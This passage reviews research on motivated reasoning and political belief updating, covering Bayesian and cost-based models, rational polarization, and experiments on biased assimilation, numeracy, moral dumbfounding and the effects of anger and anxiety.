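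Asking people how much they trust a source does not solve the problem either, because wanting to believe something can itself cause distrust. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, gives the example of a reader who likes a politician and reads in a newspaper that she abused her office for private gain. The reader cares about the politician, not the newspaper, but it is hard to keep believing in her without concluding that the newspaper is biased. In Little's model, people adopt the set of beliefs that best combines plausibility and appeal.

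Suppose a cousin who is 40% sure of H also hears the first institute's report. Three pictures remain possible:

- H is true and the institute is a lobby group (25%).
- H is false and the institute is honest (37.5%).
- H is false and the institute is a lobby group (37.5%).

If the cousin has no preference about whether H is true, the cousin decides that it is false and cannot tell whether the institute is honest. If wanting H to be true doubles the weight of the first picture, in which H is true and the institute is a lobby group, the cousin accepts that picture instead. A survey would record this as distrust of the institute, even though it resulted from wanting H to be true.

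### Whether polarization can be rational

Several philosophers and cognitive scientists go further and argue that people can move apart after seeing the same evidence without reasoning badly.

Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), imagines two people who disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder. They read the same mixed set of studies, and each becomes more confident. They might be dogmatists, who infer from their own belief that any evidence against it is misleading, and then ignore such evidence when it turns up. The philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that a belief that was justified before the contrary evidence arrived may no longer be justified afterwards, and without the belief there is no reason to ignore the evidence.

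Kelly also points out that a dogmatist with no opinion who consulted two equally reliable experts who disagreed would believe whichever one they saw first, and they might have seen that one first only because the office was closer. Kelly assumes that the order in which people acquire evidence doesn't affect what they can reasonably believe.

But people in such experiments typically pay more attention to unwelcome evidence. People are also better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieve the conclusion. Kelly defends this closer scrutiny on the grounds that someone who looks harder finds real flaws, and that it is reasonable to give less weight to a study with known flaws. The two readers started with the same studies but no longer have the same evidence, because each has noticed problems that the other missed.

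The flaws they find are a biased sample. Suppose the aunt spends an hour on each unwelcome study and five minutes on each welcome one. She should expect to find more flaws in the unwelcome studies even if the welcome ones are just as poor. Unless she allows for the difference in scrutiny, she will think her side has better evidence than it does.

Different background beliefs can also make people disagree more after they learn the same fact. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that this can happen to two Bayesians who have different views about what causes what, a result Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization* (2023). Suppose the aunt is 80% sure that a new gun law works and the nephew is 20% sure, and then recorded gun offences rise. The aunt thinks a working law leads police to find more illegal guns, so she considers a rise twice as likely if the law works as if it doesn't. The nephew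 thinks a rise means more crime, so he considers it half as likely if the law works. She is now 89% sure that the law works, and he is 11% sure.

Dorst objects that such models cannot explain polarization that people foresee. If the aunt thinks a rise would make her more confident, Bayes' rule requires her to think that a fall would make her less confident. Weighted by how likely she thinks they are, the two changes must cancel out, so she cannot expect beforehand to end up surer. Yet people can often predict how their views will shift. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no opinion on a disputed distinction in the philosophy of language, but he knew that most Oxford students accepted it and most Harvard students did not. He could foresee which way each university would move him, although his choice of university was not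 evidence about the distinction.

Dorst's own explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, which is evidence that people cannot be sure how to interpret. For example, a person sees a few letters with gaps between them and is asked whether any word fits. They start out 50% confident that one does. If they find a word, they know the answer is yes. If they don't, there may be no word or they may have missed it, so Dorst thinks they should stay close to 50%.

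Suppose you find the word half the time when there is one. If you start out 50% confident that there is one, you have a 25% chance of reaching certainty and a 75% chance of finding nothing. If finding nothing lowers your confidence only to 47%, your average confidence afterwards will be about 60%. You can therefore predict that looking for words will make you more confident that they exist. You can still expect each search to make your beliefs more accurate, because it sometimes reveals the answer and otherwise changes little. Dorst thinks political arguments work similarly. If the aunt's background beliefs make flaws in pro-gun arguments easier for her to spot, she can drift in one direction through steps that each look sensible.

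A standard Bayesian would reply that finding nothing is also evidence. Someone who knows that they find half of all words should lower their confidence to 33% after an unsuccessful search, which keeps their average confidence across successful and unsuccessful searches at exactly 50%. Dorst's argument therefore depends on whether people who are unsure how much their own failure means can reasonably give it so little weight. Even if they can, this does not show that the aunt's confidence grew this way.

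People who keep receiving the same evidence may not converge either. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that the beliefs of two ideally rational people can move further apart even when they share an endless, growing stream of evidence.

### Changing the order of information

To separate the effect of a wish from that of a prior belief, an experiment has to change the wish itself. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that researchers now mostly agree on this, but argues that earlier experiments had not done it cleanly. Kim tried to do it by randomly assigning party hostility. Earlier economics experiments gave people partly informative good or bad news and produced conflicting results. Thaler suggests this is partly because people generally respond too weakly to such news, which can hide the smaller effect of a motive. Thaler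 avoided this problem by using messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. Little and Nunnari object that real political information rarely takes this form.

Little and Nunnari used the principle that the order in which people receive information should not affect their final beliefs. Bayes' rule multiplies odds by likelihood ratios, and the product is the same in any order. This holds even if one piece of information changes the meaning of another, as long as the person eventually knows both. But if wanting one side to be right makes people ignore unwelcome facts as they arrive, that wish can affect only how they treat facts they learn after forming it. Someone who learns which side to favour before reading the facts should therefore end up with beliefs more favourable to that side than someone who learns it afterwards.

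Their first study tested whether party loyalty has this effect. They recruited 1,500 US Democrats and Republicans and showed them six state ballot propositions, such as a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposition had real supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could choose which politicians to show without deceiving anyone. Some participants saw supporters from their own party and opponents from the other, and the rest saw the reverse. Everyone also read a short passage arguing for or against the proposition. The researchers randomly varied whether the politicians or the passage came first, and asked participants before and after how likely they were to vote for the proposition.

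As Little and Nunnari note, a rational person who trusts their own judgement and their party would respond in some of the ways that researchers often attribute to motivated reasoning. For example, participants rated passages that matched their initial view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Support from their own party's politicians raised their likelihood of voting for a proposition by about 12 points, compared with support from the other party's. An argument in favour raised it by 5.5 points compared with an argument against.

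Order made no detectable difference. Motivated reasoning predicts a larger party effect when the politicians came first, but the effect was 0.8 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Little and Nunnari could rule out an increase of more than about one point. Participants were also no better at remembering passages that suited their party.

The result is evidence against a strong party filter, but a weaker one could have gone unnoticed because the passages together changed support by only four or five points. Even if participants had ignored every passage that clashed with their party's position, and nothing else had changed, the party effect would have grown by only about two points. A wish that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds once could also have gone unnoticed, since addition gives the same total in any order. The propositions had no strong link to either party, and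 people may reason differently about abortion or immigration.

The second study, also with 1,500 participants, replaced party loyalty with the task of arguing. Participants considered three of the propositions and had to write a persuasive argument for or against each, with the side chosen at random. They could earn a bonus if the researchers judged one of their arguments more persuasive than another participant's. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and others afterwards.

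Having to argue in favour rather than against raised support by about 7 points among those who learned their side afterwards, and by nearly 12 points among those who knew it from the start. Since a random assignment is not evidence about whether a proposition is good, this order effect is hard to explain with prior beliefs or distrust.

Little and Nunnari also looked for the cause of the order effect. While reading, people who knew they would argue for the proposition moved about 2 points towards it relative to people who knew they would argue against it. This shift accounts for about half of the order effect, although the researchers had not planned this test. Participants who knew their side while reading were also slightly more likely to use facts that helped it. The planned memory test again showed no significant difference. Part of the effect may also have come from learning the side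 and writing the argument at separate times, since some participants shifted after each step.

The two studies are not a controlled test of whether arguing biases people more than party loyalty does, though Little and Nunnari conclude that it does. Participants in the second study read four pieces of information instead of one, which gave them more to filter, and nobody was randomly assigned to one study or the other. The second study by itself does show that people who know which side they must defend take in information differently. They didn't need to be angry to do this, because the researchers had given them a side to defend and a chance to earn a bonus. The aunt also has a side to defend as soon as her nephew challenges her at a family dinner.

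### Models in which beliefs have costs and benefits

Other recent models are meant to explain why a wish affects belief. Each can produce results that plain Bayesian updating cannot, but they differ in what causes people to depart from the evidence.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, treats a belief as an unconscious decision with two stages. In the first, the mind uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each hypothesis is. In the second, it considers how good or bad accepting each hypothesis would be if it were true and if it were false. The person then believes the hypothesis with the highest expected value. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain or lose.

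In one of Rigoli's examples, a person estimates in the first stage that climate change has only a 20% chance of being real. Accepting it is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it is not, for an expected value of 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If the expected value of believing that climate change is a hoax is 2, the person believes in climate change anyway. Two people with the same evidence and priors can therefore reach opposite conclusions if their stakes differ, which Bayes' rule does not allow. An oil executive, for instance, would lose a great deal by wrongly accepting climate change and giving up profitable business.

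Rigoli argues that the model is also consistent with confirmation bias and backfire. But it could fit almost any belief if researchers could choose the values after observing the belief, so testing it requires a separate measure of what each person stands to gain or lose. The model also has the odd consequence that doubling all the stakes would double a person's confidence without any new evidence, because confidence is the difference between the two expected values, here 1.6.

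*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) presents a model in which people weigh how useful a belief is against the burden of adopting it. Changing a belief takes mental effort, and people may lose friends or status by doing it. Hyland and Albarracin measure the size of a change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and grows as they differ more. By this measure, going from 90% to 69% confidence is about five times as large a change as going from 90% to 82%. In computer simulations, simple versions of the model reproduced confirmation bias and attitude polarization.

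A simple model gives a third way for the aunt to reach 82%. Bayes' rule can be derived by balancing how well a belief fits the evidence against how far it is from the prior. If the aunt gives distance from the prior twice its proper weight, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 4 has the effect of 1 to 2, its square root. Her odds on H fall only to 4.5 to 1, even though she trusts the report and does not care whether H is true.

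These explanations do differ when the evidence is welcome. In a simple example, someone starts at 50% confidence in H and receives evidence that either favours H by 4 to 1 or counts against it by the same ratio. In the distrust case, the evidence is again a report from an institute that may be a lobby group.

| Explanation | Belief in H after unwelcome evidence | Belief in H after welcome evidence |
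|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayesian updating | 20% | 80% |
| Distrust of an institute that may always report "not H" | 33% | 100% |
| A wish for H that doubles the odds | 33% | 89% |
| A doubled cost of changing one's mind | 33% | 67% |

A person who dislikes changing their beliefs is slow to accept good news as well as bad, whereas a person who wants something to be true accepts good news about it too readily. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing responses to good and bad news if they knew how strong the evidence was, but in politics they rarely do.

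People may overestimate the social penalty for changing their minds. Hyland and Albarracin cite studies in which American partisans expected far more backlash from their own side for dissenting than they received. Thinking about their past loyalty to the group made them less worried. If fear of backlash keeps the aunt from changing her mind, reassurance that her friends will stand by her might help more than another table of figures.

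Laboratory tasks can set the exact strength of the evidence. In an experiment in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026), participants saw two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y filled with purple and orange balls in different proportions. A computer secretly chose a cart and an urn, then drew a ball. Participants saw the ball's colour and reported how likely it was that the urn was X. In some rounds they earned the same amount for either urn, and in others they earned more if it was X, which gave them a reason to hope for X without changing the evidence.

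The two carts play the part of two stories that could explain the same fact. A Bayesian considers both and averages them according to how well each fits. Other people pick the story that fits best and forget the other one, which makes them more vulnerable to a wish. For example, suppose the balls are purple in these proportions:

| | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 80% | 40% |
| Cart B | 40% | 90% |

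After a purple ball is drawn, cart B fits the evidence slightly better than cart A, so a best-fit thinker assumes cart B and gives X a 31% chance. A Bayesian, who weighs both carts, gives X 48%. Suppose that hoping for X makes a purple ball from X seem 1.3 times as likely as it is. Cart A then appears to fit slightly better, so the best-fit thinker assumes cart A instead and raises the estimate to 72%, while the Bayesian's estimate rises only to 55%.

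Qiao used the rounds with equal pay to classify participants. More than 60% reasoned roughly like Bayesians and about 17% were best-fit thinkers, while the rest barely moved from their starting beliefs. When X paid more, belief in X rose by 8.4 percentage points among best-fit thinkers but only 0.5 points among Bayesians. Across all participants, the rise was 1.7 points. Plain Bayesian updating predicts no rise at all, because the payment gives no information about which urn the computer chose.

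The size of each group depends on the statistical method. When Qiao allowed some groups to answer less consistently than others, about a third of participants were classified as best-fit thinkers, though payment still affected them more than it affected the Bayesians. Qiao also predicted that the effect would be strongest when the two carts fit almost equally well, but the evidence was inconclusive. In a separate survey, participants with more extreme views about the economy were more likely to be best-fit thinkers. If that pattern extends to political arguments, an average over everyone could hide a minority whose wishes strongly affect their beliefs.

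## Laboratory studies of how people rate unwelcome evidence

Researchers can calculate the exact strength of the evidence from Qiao's coloured balls, but not that of a study of the death penalty. Psychologists who study real disputes have therefore usually asked people on both sides to rate the quality of the evidence and compared their ratings.

### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 24 who firmly supported capital punishment and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two fictitious studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method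 went with which conclusion.

For each study, the students first saw a card with the main result and reported how it had changed their views. They then read about the method and about criticisms of it, rated the study, wrote a short explanation, and reported once more how their views had changed. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint the results. On a scale from −8 to 8, the students gave these average ratings of how convincing each study was:

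| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Study that found no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Lord and colleagues had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one favouring each side. Their ratings showed biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's existing view, though opponents were hardly impressed by the study that favoured their own side. After reading both studies, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents reported becoming 1.7 points less favourable. The researchers concluded that mixed evidence pushes people further apart.

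After seeing only the result cards, however, both groups of students said they had moved in the direction of each study. Supporters reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty after the unwelcome result, and opponents reported moving 0.4 points in favour of it after theirs. After reading the details and criticisms, supporters instead said that the unwelcome study had left them 0.7 points more in favour. That fits Kelly's suggestion that people move further apart because they find different flaws in the same evidence, although here the researchers supplied many of the flaws.

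### Reported change and measured change

Lord and colleagues asked the students to judge how much their views on the death penalty had changed, rather than asking for their opinion again at the end and comparing the two answers. A supporter who has just explained in writing why a study is worthless may say "more in favour than before" and mean little more than "still in favour".

*The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) reported four studies comparing people's own reports of attitude change with direct measurements taken before and after they read essays. Participants again rated essays on their own side more highly. They also reported moving further apart on capital punishment, but not on affirmative action. The direct measurements showed no polarization.

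Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished two changes that researchers had been calling by the same name. Some people move from a moderate position to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao regard as genuine polarization. Others start with no real opinion and form a moderate one, which nobody would normally call a failure to respond to evidence. Kuhn and Lao found that genuine polarization occurs, but not often, after people read mixed evidence. Their data also suggested that the change comes from thinking about the issue, whether or not people receive new evidence.

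Even if a study measured polarization, that would not show that people were biased. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

### Arguments about guns and affirmative action

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that other researchers had missed polarization because they used arguments that were too bland and measures that were too crude. Someone who starts with the most extreme answer on a scale can't give a more extreme one later. Taber and Lodge took their arguments from political parties and campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association, and measured attitudes with six questions instead of one. They ran two experiments, the first with 126 politics students and the second with 136.

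Each student did two tasks, one on gun control and the other on affirmative action. In the first task, a computer screen listed the sources of 16 hidden arguments, and the students could open eight. In the second, they read four arguments on each side and rated the strength of each from 0 to 100. The instructions told them to put their feelings aside and warned that they would have to explain the controversy to other students, which should have strengthened their motive to be accurate.

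Students with strong attitudes and students who knew a lot about politics rated arguments for their own side higher than opposing arguments. Taber and Lodge call this the prior attitude effect. The effect was mostly small or absent among the least knowledgeable students and those with weak attitudes.

The computer also recorded how long each student spent on each argument. Across all students, counter-attitudinal arguments took only a second or two longer, a difference that could be due to chance, but knowledgeable students and those with strong attitudes spent 25% to 50% longer on them. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They had more thoughts about the counter-attitudinal ones, and nearly all of these were critical. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) had already reported the same pattern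 of longer scrutiny, more refutation and lower ratings in two experiments. When Taber and Lodge's students could choose what to read, the most knowledgeable took 70% to 75% of their arguments from groups they agreed with.

Taber and Lodge also compared attitudes before and after each task and found polarization. Among students who rated affirmative action arguments, the most knowledgeable third ended with attitudes about 27% more extreme than before. Students whose ratings were the most lopsided also became more extreme, while the more even-handed ones did not.

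These results are harder to interpret than the ratings of two invented studies because campaign groups argue from values as well as facts. If the nephew argues that self-defence is a basic right, his aunt may give the argument 20 out of 100 because she cares less about that right than about safety. Her rating then follows from her values, and she would give it even if she did not want to reach any particular conclusion. Knowledgeable students may also write more objections because they know more real ones. Taber and Lodge have some sympathy with this reading, and say that "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their article, since much political information comes from opponents with an interest in misleading people. But they reply that someone who bends all new information to fit an existing view can no longer learn from the world.

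A separate weakness in the evidence for polarization is that Taber and Lodge had no comparison group that answered the attitude questions twice without reading arguments in between. If Kuhn and Lao are right that thinking about an issue is enough to polarize attitudes, such a group might have polarized too. In three of Taber and Lodge's four comparisons, students' answers to the six questions were more consistent with one another the second time, as one would expect if some students were still working out their position.

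Taber and Lodge believe that an automatic feeling triggers all this, but they did not measure their students' moods. Dickinson (2022), in *Political ideology, mood response, and the confirmation bias*, repeated the gun control ratings with 611 Americans and asked them about feelings such as anger, irritation and happiness after each argument. The ratings were biased again. Across this and two further tasks, political statements that clashed with people's ideology clearly worsened their mood. There was also some evidence, though less consistent across tasks, that people in a worse mood were more biased. Dickinson measured these moods but did not assign them, so it is uncertain whether people rate an argument as weak because it irritates them or are irritated because the argument is weak.

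### Misreading a table of numbers

Arguments from campaign groups have no correct rating. A table of numbers can have a correct reading, and Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used this to find out who makes mistakes and when. They gave 1,111 American adults the results of a fictional study. For some participants, it was about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime. Suppose the table had looked like this:

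| | Cities where crime fell | Cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on concealed handguns | 210 | 70 |
| No ban | 100 | 20 |

Crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban (210 of 280) and 83% of the cities without one (100 of 120), so cities with a ban did worse. Two misleading comparisons make the ban seem to work. The first is that crime fell in 210 cities with a ban and rose in only 70, which ignores the cities without a ban. The second is that crime fell in more cities with a ban (210) than without one (100), which ignores how many cities there were of each kind.

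Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts led to the wrong answer. They swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer. Some participants saw the same numbers presented as results from a skin cream trial, a subject on which Democrats and Republicans have no reason to differ. All participants also took a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

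Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong one of two answers, which is worse than chance. Numeracy helped a great deal when the table was about a skin cream, and about 75% of the top tenth on the numeracy test answered correctly. When the table was about a gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth did, and numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimate that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly if the right answer was politically welcome, compared with 25 points for less numerate people.

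According to Kahan, numerate people use their skill selectively. The aunt would look at the table above, see that the ban seems to work, and stop. Her nephew would dislike that answer, so he would look again and work out the percentages. If the headings were swapped, their reactions would be reversed. If political disagreement about facts came from a lack of skill, more numerate people should have disagreed less.

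People can also check selectively because a result surprises them, without wanting to protect their group. Shoppers add up a bill again when the total is higher than they expected, and people confident that gun bans reduce crime have the same reason to suspect a mistake when a table seems to show the opposite. The finding that numeracy widens the gap is also statistically fragile. The 20-point difference (45 versus 25) has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4. Only about a tenth of participants scored as high as the "highly numerate" people in the estimate, and only around half of those saw a gun table.

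Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Ballarini and Sloman reported a failed replication in a study that mainly tested a way to reduce bias, but Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether the study was a convincing replication. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) was a stronger challenge. The researchers fixed their analysis before collecting data and, with a large sample, did not find that numeracy increased the bias.

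*When Beliefs Collide with Evidence* describes three experiments, with 1,385 participants in total, that measured effort directly. In two of them, the researchers timed how long participants spent on a data table. In the third, they recorded cardiovascular responses, which change as people work harder. Participants again showed the basic bias, doing better when the correct answer agreed with their beliefs. More numerate people worked harder and made fewer mistakes, but showed no sign of being more biased. Participants did not put in more effort when the answer was unwelcome. Taber and Lodge's more partisan students did spend longer on unwelcome arguments, perhaps because people are more inclined to rebut an argument than a table.

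In the last of the three experiments, some participants received instructions on how to solve the problem. They were more accurate, but they were still better at reaching answers they agreed with, by about the same margin as participants without instructions. More effort was reliably associated with greater accuracy only among those who had the instructions. Someone who studies a table for ten minutes without knowing to compare percentages may be no closer to the answer.

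### Believers in other drugs

Most of these studies compare people who hold a belief with people who do not, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. *Belief in Hydroxychloroquine During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) addresses this problem by varying the drug's name. Some politicians and doctors promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 before trials showed that it did not work. In two preregistered experiments, believers and nonbelievers in the drug read evidence about its effects. The text called it hydroxychloroquine for some participants and "Drug A" for others.

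After reading the evidence, believers in hydroxychloroquine were more willing than non-believers to endorse it, but they were also more willing to endorse Drug A, about which they had no belief to defend. In the second experiment, they were also more willing to endorse a treatment for something other than COVID-19. Motivated reasoning could explain their response to hydroxychloroquine, but they may instead be more hopeful about medicines in general or worse at reading trial results.

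The neutral label lets researchers estimate how much of the gap comes from the belief. In an invented example, 60% of believers and 20% of non-believers endorse hydroxychloroquine, while 45% and 20% endorse Drug A. Without Drug A, a researcher would attribute the whole 40-point gap to the belief. With it, the researcher can attribute 25 of those points to a general difference between the two groups and only the other 15 to the drug's name. The same calculation applies to any dispute in which researchers can hide what the evidence is about. The skin cream in Kahan's study has a similar role, and Democrats and Republicans did equally well on that version. However, a neutral label cannot show whether the effect comes from a wish or a prior belief, because hiding the drug's name removes the influence of both.

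### Treating an anecdote as evidence

In four studies reported in *Believe What You Will*, a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, Jettinghoff (2025) asked participants to decide whether various pieces of information counted as evidence. Participants were sceptical of good information that went against a preferred belief, and they accepted weak information, such as an anecdote or the opinion of a single non-expert, when it supported one. Jettinghoff argues that explanations of biased ratings based on prior beliefs are incomplete because they usually address only people's suspicion of unwelcome evidence.

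The second habit is harder to defend. The aunt may have good reasons to doubt a study that finds gun laws have no effect, but those reasons do not make a neighbour's story about a burglar who could not get a gun much evidence that the laws work. She can still reasonably give her prior beliefs some weight, because a story that fits what she already knows is more likely to be true. The word "evidence" also expresses some approval, so some participants may have used it for anything they agreed with, without becoming surer of their view.

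Kunda assumed that people need to feel objective. Jettinghoff asked people whether feelings, loyalties and moral goals should be allowed to influence what they believe about facts. Many said yes, especially for moral goals. Only participants who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias. In the last two studies, however, even people who said that only evidence should count accepted anecdotes more readily when they had a moral reason to want the conclusion.

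If Jettinghoff is right, some people will not mind being told that they are biased. The aunt might answer that a decent person should give laws meant to protect children the benefit of the doubt.

### People who run out of reasons

Moral disputes allow a more drastic test, in which an interviewer rebuts every argument a person offers. Around 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about 30 students this way. In one of their stories, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, tell no one, and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. If they mentioned birth defects, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and if they mentioned emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that there had been none. Many eventually admitted that they could not explain their view, but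 still held it. Haidt's theory predicts this response, which is called moral dumbfounding.

Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2015 that most of these people do have reasons. Their participants tended to doubt the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. A risky act can also be wrong even if no one is hurt, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. Other participants thought incest is wrong in itself, and no fact about contraception counts against that view. Once the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either kind of reason, hardly any dumbfounded participants remained.

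Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that ticking a reason on a list does not show that a judgement rests on it. Someone who has no idea why incest is wrong might accept "it could cause harm" when a researcher suggests it. In three studies, McHugh's team credited participants with a reason only if they had also stated it in their own words. In two of these studies, the team also checked whether participants applied the harm principle consistently in other situations, and few did. By these stricter standards, some people were dumbfounded after all.

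How common dumbfounding is therefore depends on what counts as having a reason. Royzman's test counts too many people who adopt a reason after the fact, and McHugh's leaves out too many who have a good reason but can't put it into words, as most native speakers can't explain the grammar of a sentence they know to be correct. When the nephew has answered his aunt's last argument against assault rifles and she still says they are wrong, he cannot infer that she has only a feeling left. The interviews also recorded mainly whether people kept their verdict, so they could have missed a student who went from certain to fairly sure that Julie and Mark did wrong.

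### Ratings and beliefs in the same people

Lord and colleagues gave every student one study on each side, so they could not compare students who had read different evidence. Guess and Coppock added those comparisons. They recruited 686 people online (according to the article's *Errata*), nearly all of them clear supporters or opponents of the death penalty, and randomly assigned each person two reports to read. Each report found that the death penalty reduces crime, that it increases crime, or that the data show no clear pattern. The materials were lightly updated versions of the originals.

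The earlier results recurred among the 118 people who read one report on each side. On the scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the report in favour of deterrence 4.1 points more convincing than the one against, and opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. Supporters again said the evidence had made them more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents again said it had made them less so.

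However, people randomly assigned to read two reports in favour of deterrence ended up believing in it more than people assigned to read two against. The difference was about one point on a 7-point scale, and was nearly the same for supporters and opponents. The political scientists Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu have also found biased ratings without polarization. Readers who give a study a low rating therefore probably dislike it, but it may still have changed their beliefs.

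Attitudes moved less than beliefs did in the same comparison. Reading two favourable reports rather than two unfavourable ones shifted support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among its supporters and 0.23 among its opponents, and the shift among opponents could be due to chance. Opponents who read one report on each side averaged about 1.8 on an attitude scale that starts at 1, so they had little room to become more opposed, and a small backfire would have been hard to detect. Their belief in deterrence averaged about 2.5, so it had more room to fall, but favourable reports raised it.

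Everyone in this experiment read calm summaries of research with no opponent present. Guess and Coppock suspect that evidence could still push people's views further apart in disputes where the two sides routinely insult each other.

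## Experiments on anger, anxiety and emotional control

If anger stops the aunt from accepting her nephew's figures, she should accept more of them when she is less angry. Dickinson only measured moods, so testing this prediction requires experiments that change them.

### Producing and measuring an emotion

To make volunteers angry or anxious, researchers may ask them to write about a time they felt that way, or show them threatening pictures or news. They usually use a questionnaire to check whether this worked. One of the most common, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, lists 20 feelings such as "hostile", "nervous" and "proud", and people rate how strongly they feel each one. Halko, Halonen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sad but true* that repeated questions about feelings can change those feelings, so some laboratories record facial expressions, heart rate or sweating instead.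 A racing heart shows arousal, but not whether the person is angry, frightened or delighted.

It also matters what the emotion is about. If a researcher has the aunt write about an old quarrel with her landlord, her anger is incidental. She can read the same figures as someone who wrote about breakfast, so any difference in how they update their beliefs must come from the writing task. But anger at a landlord gives her no reason to be hard on her nephew, so the effect may be weaker than at a real family dinner.

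Integral anger is more realistic but harder to isolate. To make the aunt angry about guns, a researcher has to tell her something about guns or gun owners, which may change her beliefs as well as anger her. Tappin and colleagues found the same problem in experiments on motivation. In *What Triggers Public Opposition to Immigration?*, Brader, Valentino and Suhay (2008) gave a national sample of Americans news about the costs of immigration. White participants became far more opposed to immigration when the story featured Latino immigrants than when it featured Europeans. Brader and colleagues conclude that the story increased opposition by making people anxious and not simply by changing their beliefs. But they randomly assigned the immigrants' origin, not the anxiety, so the conclusion depends on statistical assumptions about what else the story changed.

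### Anger and anxiety compared

Affective intelligence theory predicts that anxiety makes people more open to new evidence but anger does not. According to MacKuen, Wolak and colleagues (2010) in *Civic Engagements*, repeated fights with familiar opponents over familiar issues make people angry, which prepares them to defend their convictions, stand by their allies and oppose compromise. Unfamiliar situations instead make them anxious, and they become more willing to consider opposing views and to compromise.

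If this account is right, the aunt and her nephew should have a better conversation about a subject they have never discussed than about gun control. That seems likely, but anger may not be the reason. People usually have firmer beliefs about issues they have argued over for years, so a calm Bayesian would also change their mind less about them.

The claim about anxiety has met other objections. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Emotional Citizen* summarises the favourable evidence: anxious voters pay more attention to political information, learn more and are more likely to desert their party. *The anxious and ambivalent partisan* gives three other explanations for the link between anxiety and weaker party loyalty. Anxiety may change which candidate people prefer without weakening their loyalty. People may become anxious because they have already stopped liking their party's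 candidate. Or the survey questions meant to measure anxiety may instead pick up mixed feelings about the party. The evidence on learning is also weaker than it looks, because anxious people tend to say they search for more political information, but the link disappears when researchers record what people actually look at.

*Emotions, Partisanship, and Misperceptions* (Weeks, 2015) reports an experiment on political misinformation that varied participants' anger and anxiety. Angry participants judged false claims in a more partisan way and formed beliefs that suited their own party. Anxious participants sometimes relied less on their party and more on whatever information was in front of them. An anxious person may therefore believe a false claim about their own side that an angry person would have dismissed.

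Some participants also saw a correction, which made their beliefs more accurate regardless of their emotion or party. In Weeks's experiment, anger affected what people believed before they saw good evidence, but it did not stop them from responding to it. Suhay and Erisen (2018) also linked anger to biased assimilation, but Guess and Coppock's experiment on the death penalty showed that people can rate evidence in a biased way and still update their beliefs.

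Incidental anger can also strengthen partisanship. In *Seeing Red*, Huber, Van Boven and colleagues (2015) ran two studies, one about Hurricane Katrina and the other about the shooting of Representative Gabrielle Giffords in Arizona. Anger made identifying as a Republican a stronger predictor of people's attitudes, and it made people see the parties as further apart. However, the studies measured existing attitudes, not how angry people respond to an argument.

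Anger might also make people less likely to change their beliefs by making them less trusting. Webster (2018) found in *Essays on Anger, Personality, and American Political Behavior* that anger lowered trust in government, whether it was about politics or something unrelated. Someone angry about traffic may therefore trust government homicide figures less, whichever side the figures support.

*Angry and Wrong* (Weeks, 2024) surveyed the same Americans three times during the 2020 election. It found that partisan media, especially conservative outlets, could make people angrier over time, and that this anger was associated with less accurate political beliefs later. This order fits the idea that anger misleads people, but the same broadcasts could have caused both the anger and the false beliefs.

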